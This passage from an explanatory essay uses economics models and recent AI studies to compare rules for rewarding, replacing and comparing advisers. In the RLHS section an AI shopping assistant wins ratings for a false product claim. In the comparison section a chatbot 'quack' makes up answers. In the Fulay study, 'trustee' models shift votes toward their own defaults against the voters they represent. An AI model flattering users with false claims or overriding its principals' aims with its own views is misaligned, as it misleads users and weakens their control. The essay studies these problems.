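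Checking whether the question was answerable can work. A competent expert who knows that it wasn't will say so, because only an incompetent one would answer it. With these numbers, incompetent experts still bluff half the time, since the question might have been answerable. If the user also learns the right answer, incompetent experts gain nothing by bluffing.

Usually only another expert can tell whether a question was answerable, so Backus and Little suggest having other experts manage those who work on hard questions. Their example is technology companies that hire academic economists to lead research labs, instead of assigning experts to project teams and judging them by A/B tests. The arrangement depends on how independent and skilled the expert managers are. As Ashworth and Shotts found for the news media, a reviewer who wrongly criticises unpopular advice can cause pandering that wouldn't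 otherwise occur. Developers can apply the idea more cheaply by adding questions they know are unanswerable to their release tests.

### When to replace

A user can also protect an adviser from her reactions by giving it a fixed contract. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, compares officials who face re-election with officials who don't. The officials always know which option is right, but some want a different one. Here, the judge is an adviser with a secure contract for two decisions, and the politician is an adviser whose contract comes up for renewal after the first.

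Suppose the popular option is right 60 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of advisers share the user's aims, and the others always prefer the wrong option. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| The user decides alone | 1.20 |
| Secure adviser | 1.40 |
| Renewable adviser that cares more about this decision than about renewal, no feedback | 1.44 |
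| Renewable adviser that cares more about renewal, no feedback | 1.30 |
| Renewable adviser that cares more about renewal, feedback very likely | 1.70 |

Without feedback, an adviser that cares most about renewal recommends the popular option in the first decision, whatever it knows, and is right 60 per cent of the time. The user learns nothing about its aims from that choice, so whoever makes the second decision is right 70 per cent of the time. She would do better to give the adviser a secure contract. But if she is very likely to learn the right answer before renewal, even advisers whose aims differ from hers choose correctly the first time, and a secure contract would remove the pressure to do so. If the popular option were right 80 per cent of the time, she would get an average of 1.6 of the two decisions right alone and would need an adviser only if she could count on feedback.

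Security also encourages research. An adviser that will name the popular option anyway has no reason to find out which option is right, so Maskin and Tirole recommend giving highly technical decisions to officials who don't face re-election. They would also give those officials less discretion, because the public learns nothing useful from a bad choice if it can't remove whoever made it. The evidence they cite on judges is mixed. One study found more employment discrimination claims in American states where judges face re-election and attributed this to the judges' incentives. Other work they cite suggests that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones.

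In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, Aghion and Jackson (2014) look for an arrangement between full job security and constant review. They open with Abraham Lincoln's frustration at General McClellan, who wouldn't use his army. In their model, a leader wants only to keep the job, doesn't know whether they are competent, and can always hide incompetence by doing nothing.

A café example shows what it takes to get a leader, here the owner, to act. Each year an adviser recommends either opening a branch or waiting. A good branch earns 1, a bad one loses 1.5, and waiting earns nothing and reveals nothing. Good opportunities arise in half of all years. Half of all advisers are competent and receive signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, while the rest receive worthless signals. If the owner dismisses advisers only for failures, advisers will always tell her to wait.

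One solution, which Aghion and Jackson call the stick, is to dismiss some of the advisers who recommend waiting. When a new adviser's signal is favourable, a branch has a 65 per cent chance of success, so an adviser that considers only the next renewal won't recommend opening unless the owner dismisses at least 35 per cent of those who recommend waiting. But competent advisers are right to wait about half the time, and at that rate they would lose the job in about 27.5 per cent of years (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2).

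The carrot is a trial period followed by tenure. If the owner makes the job permanent after three successes and no failures, she has a 20 per cent chance of keeping an incompetent adviser. Aghion and Jackson find that the stick is better when replacing a leader is easy and the carrot is better when it is hard. More generally, the best rule uses random dismissal early and tenure later.

Either rule works only if the user can commit to it. If she decides each year whether to replace the adviser, it keeps recommending caution and never gives her a reason to pay for a replacement. Aghion and Jackson show that she can then do worse than if she replaced the adviser every year, since an adviser that is certain to leave has nothing to lose by following its evidence. A term limit gives the adviser some of that freedom with fewer replacements. Dutta and Yanni (2017), in *On Inducing Agents with Term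 Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, find that a limit of two periods considerably helps someone in her position.

These leaders want only to stay in office, but an adviser who also wants to earn a bonus or avoid effort may abuse tenure, as the models by Schottmüller and by Acharya and colleagues suggest. The power to drop an adviser is also the user's main protection against faults that no model anticipated, so it makes sense to limit when and on what grounds she can use it rather than remove it.

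A user who keeps the power to replace an adviser can still wait to see how its advice works out before judging it. AI developers usually collect ratings as soon as a conversation ends, before the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which a person or another language model rates the conversation after seeing a simulated account of what happened when the user acted on the advice. A shopping assistant that wrongly claims a coffee machine has a milk steamer might get a high rating on the spot, but not from someone who has seen a simulation in which the machine arrives without one. This reduces the reward for raising false hopes, because the rating no longer depends on what the user predicts.

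Simulation avoids the wait for real outcomes, but the ratings are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator contains the same error about a drug or an investment as the assistant, the simulated outcome will make the bad advice look good. Ratings collected after real outcomes avoid this problem, but they arrive slowly and only from users who reply.

Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that continuity is itself an incentive for AI agents that work for the same person over months, and that replacing an agent destroys that incentive. Su supports this mainly with theory and simulation. In 240 runs with two real models, persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success at tasks with checkable answers. Changing the resources the models received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at nearly five times the cost. The experiment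 didn't test pandering, but it gives little reason to expect that merely telling a model its job is safe would make it more candid.

### Whether to compare

A user who can't verify advice can still compare two advisers. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge with some information of her own must choose between a speaker who knows the truth and one who knows nothing. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The paper's main application is to people comparing two chatbots' answers.

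A small version shows how this can keep the informed speaker honest. A new café will take £80,000, £100,000 or £120,000, each equally likely. The owner's own estimate is either £10,000 too high or £10,000 too low, so an estimate of £90,000 rules out £120,000. She hears one figure from an expert and another from a quack. If her estimate rules out one of them, she knows the other speaker is the expert. If both figures are possible, and the quack names each figure equally often, she has no reason to prefer either speaker.

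The quack's behaviour depends on what she does in those cases. If she tosses a coin, the quack has a one in three chance of being chosen when it says £100,000, but only a one in four chance when it says £80,000 or £120,000, because she can rule those out more often, so it favours the middle. If she instead picks the more extreme figure two-thirds of the time, the quack has the same chance (about 28 per cent) whatever it says, so it has no reason to favour the middle. The expert then does best by telling the truth, and she picks the expert 72 per cent of the time. The paper proves that no other procedure, even one she could commit to in advance, would identify the expert more often in its model.

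This result is encouraging because it holds even though the judge never learns the outcome. But it requires her to lean towards the less expected answer when she can't otherwise decide, whereas raters in the preference data often lean towards agreement. It also requires one speaker to know more than the other, since two chatbots with the same gaps in their knowledge could both give her the answer she expects. Even when these conditions hold, the quack still makes up its answers. In the paper's extensions, where some answers are more likely in advance or one speaker starts with a better reputation, the quack moves towards safer answers while the expert stays truthful.

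Comparison can also distort advice if the adviser knows about it in advance. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, an adviser tries to steer the user's final estimate to a target, which may be the truth. Suppose that the café owner expects £100,000, the adviser knows that the right figure is £120,000, and an AI assistant would say £100,000. If she consults the assistant, she averages her own figure, the adviser's and the assistant's.

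| Chance that she consults the AI | What the adviser says | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | £140,000 | £120,000 |
| Half | About £146,000 | £123,000 without the AI, £115,000 with it |
| Certain | £160,000 | £120,000 |

The adviser exaggerates in every row, but it misses the target only when it doesn't know whether the owner will ask the AI. She can remove this error by telling the adviser whether she will. In an experiment with 69 people, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate when they also had advice from two AI sources, much as the owner does here. A simple policy of offsetting the second source's error made their final forecasts more accurate on average, though not perfect.

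The model assumes the owner believes the "£160,000" figure. If she learned what the adviser was doing, she would discount it, and she couldn't safely pass it on to a bank. An adviser that wanted her approval might also copy the AI's answer instead of offsetting it, as Prendergast's worker copied the boss. It is safer to collect both opinions before either adviser knows what the other has said, and to ask each for its evidence as well as its conclusion.

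### Whose judgment to serve

All these rules assume that the user wants to know what is true. Often she also wants help deciding what to do, and then even an accurate adviser has to choose between her present wishes and its own view of her interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from political theory between a *delegate*, who does what the people it represents would do, and a *trustee*, who uses its own judgment about what is good for them.

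Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four language models to vote on policy questions on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off each person would be under a "yes" and a "no", in the short and the long term, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total.

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted with the experts more often. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. On fifteen contested policies, they moved towards the model's default, meaning the position it gave when no voter was specified. Agreement with that default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Average support for more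 immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

The apparent gain in expertise is hard to separate from the bias, because every model's default agreed with the experts on all five consensus topics. A trustee that only followed its own defaults would have produced both the gain and the bias. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the trustees had served them well.

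In practice, an adviser can treat questions about the evidence separately from questions about the client's aims. It can act as a trustee about the evidence and tell the café owner that the station site will probably earn more, even if she hoped otherwise. It can still act as a delegate about her aims and accept that she would rather earn less and live near the shop. Rules that protect the adviser from her disapproval are easiest to defend when the question is about evidence. When it is about her aims, her disapproval is often the best evidence that the advice was wrong.

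### Rules for quick and slow outcomes

Suppose that the café owner now needs two advisers, one to forecast each week's takings and one to recommend sites for new branches.

The forecaster's employer learns every seven days whether the answers were right, so she can rely on outcomes. She asks for probabilities, scores every forecast and ignores how much she liked any of them. Because she orders fresh food based on the probabilities, she picks the steeper linear rule from the first table, and a colleague draws the lot at the end of the year. She accepts a 30 per cent chance of losing a strong forecaster in return for honest forecasts. If the forecasts mattered less to her than finding the right person, she would use the cut-off. She doesn't need to offer tenure or hire a reviewer. The same rules would suit an AI assistant whose work she can test quickly.

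The site adviser makes eight recommendations a year. The client may learn how one of them turned out several years later, and she will never see what the rejected sites would have earned. At the rate of learning calculated earlier, she would need more than a century of results to tell an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. She therefore has the adviser's analysis checked instead. She signs a three-year contract that lets her dismiss the adviser only if it fails a review. An outside expert, who doesn't know which site she prefers, reviews a random selection of the recommendations. If the adviser says the data can't settle the question and the expert agrees, it passes.

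Suppose careful work passes 90 per cent of reviews and careless work passes 50 per cent. Suppose also that keeping the contract is again worth £20,000 and careful work costs £1,000 per recommendation. The reviewer then has to examine at least one recommendation in eight, or one a year, since 1/8 × 0.4 × £20,000 = £1,000. If each review costs £2,000, she pays £250 per recommendation. A careless adviser has a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting all three years (0.5³), compared with 73 per cent for a careful one (0.9³).

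She might think it unfair to dismiss more than a quarter of careful advisers. If she required a second, independent review before each dismissal, a careful adviser would fail both reviews 1 per cent of the time and a careless one 25 per cent. To keep the same incentive, she would have to review about one recommendation in five, or five over the three years. A careful adviser's risk of dismissal would fall from 27 to about 5 per cent, but a careless one would have a 24 per cent chance of keeping the job. The threat of dismissal also weakens as the contract nears its end, so she should hold back part of the fee until the last review.
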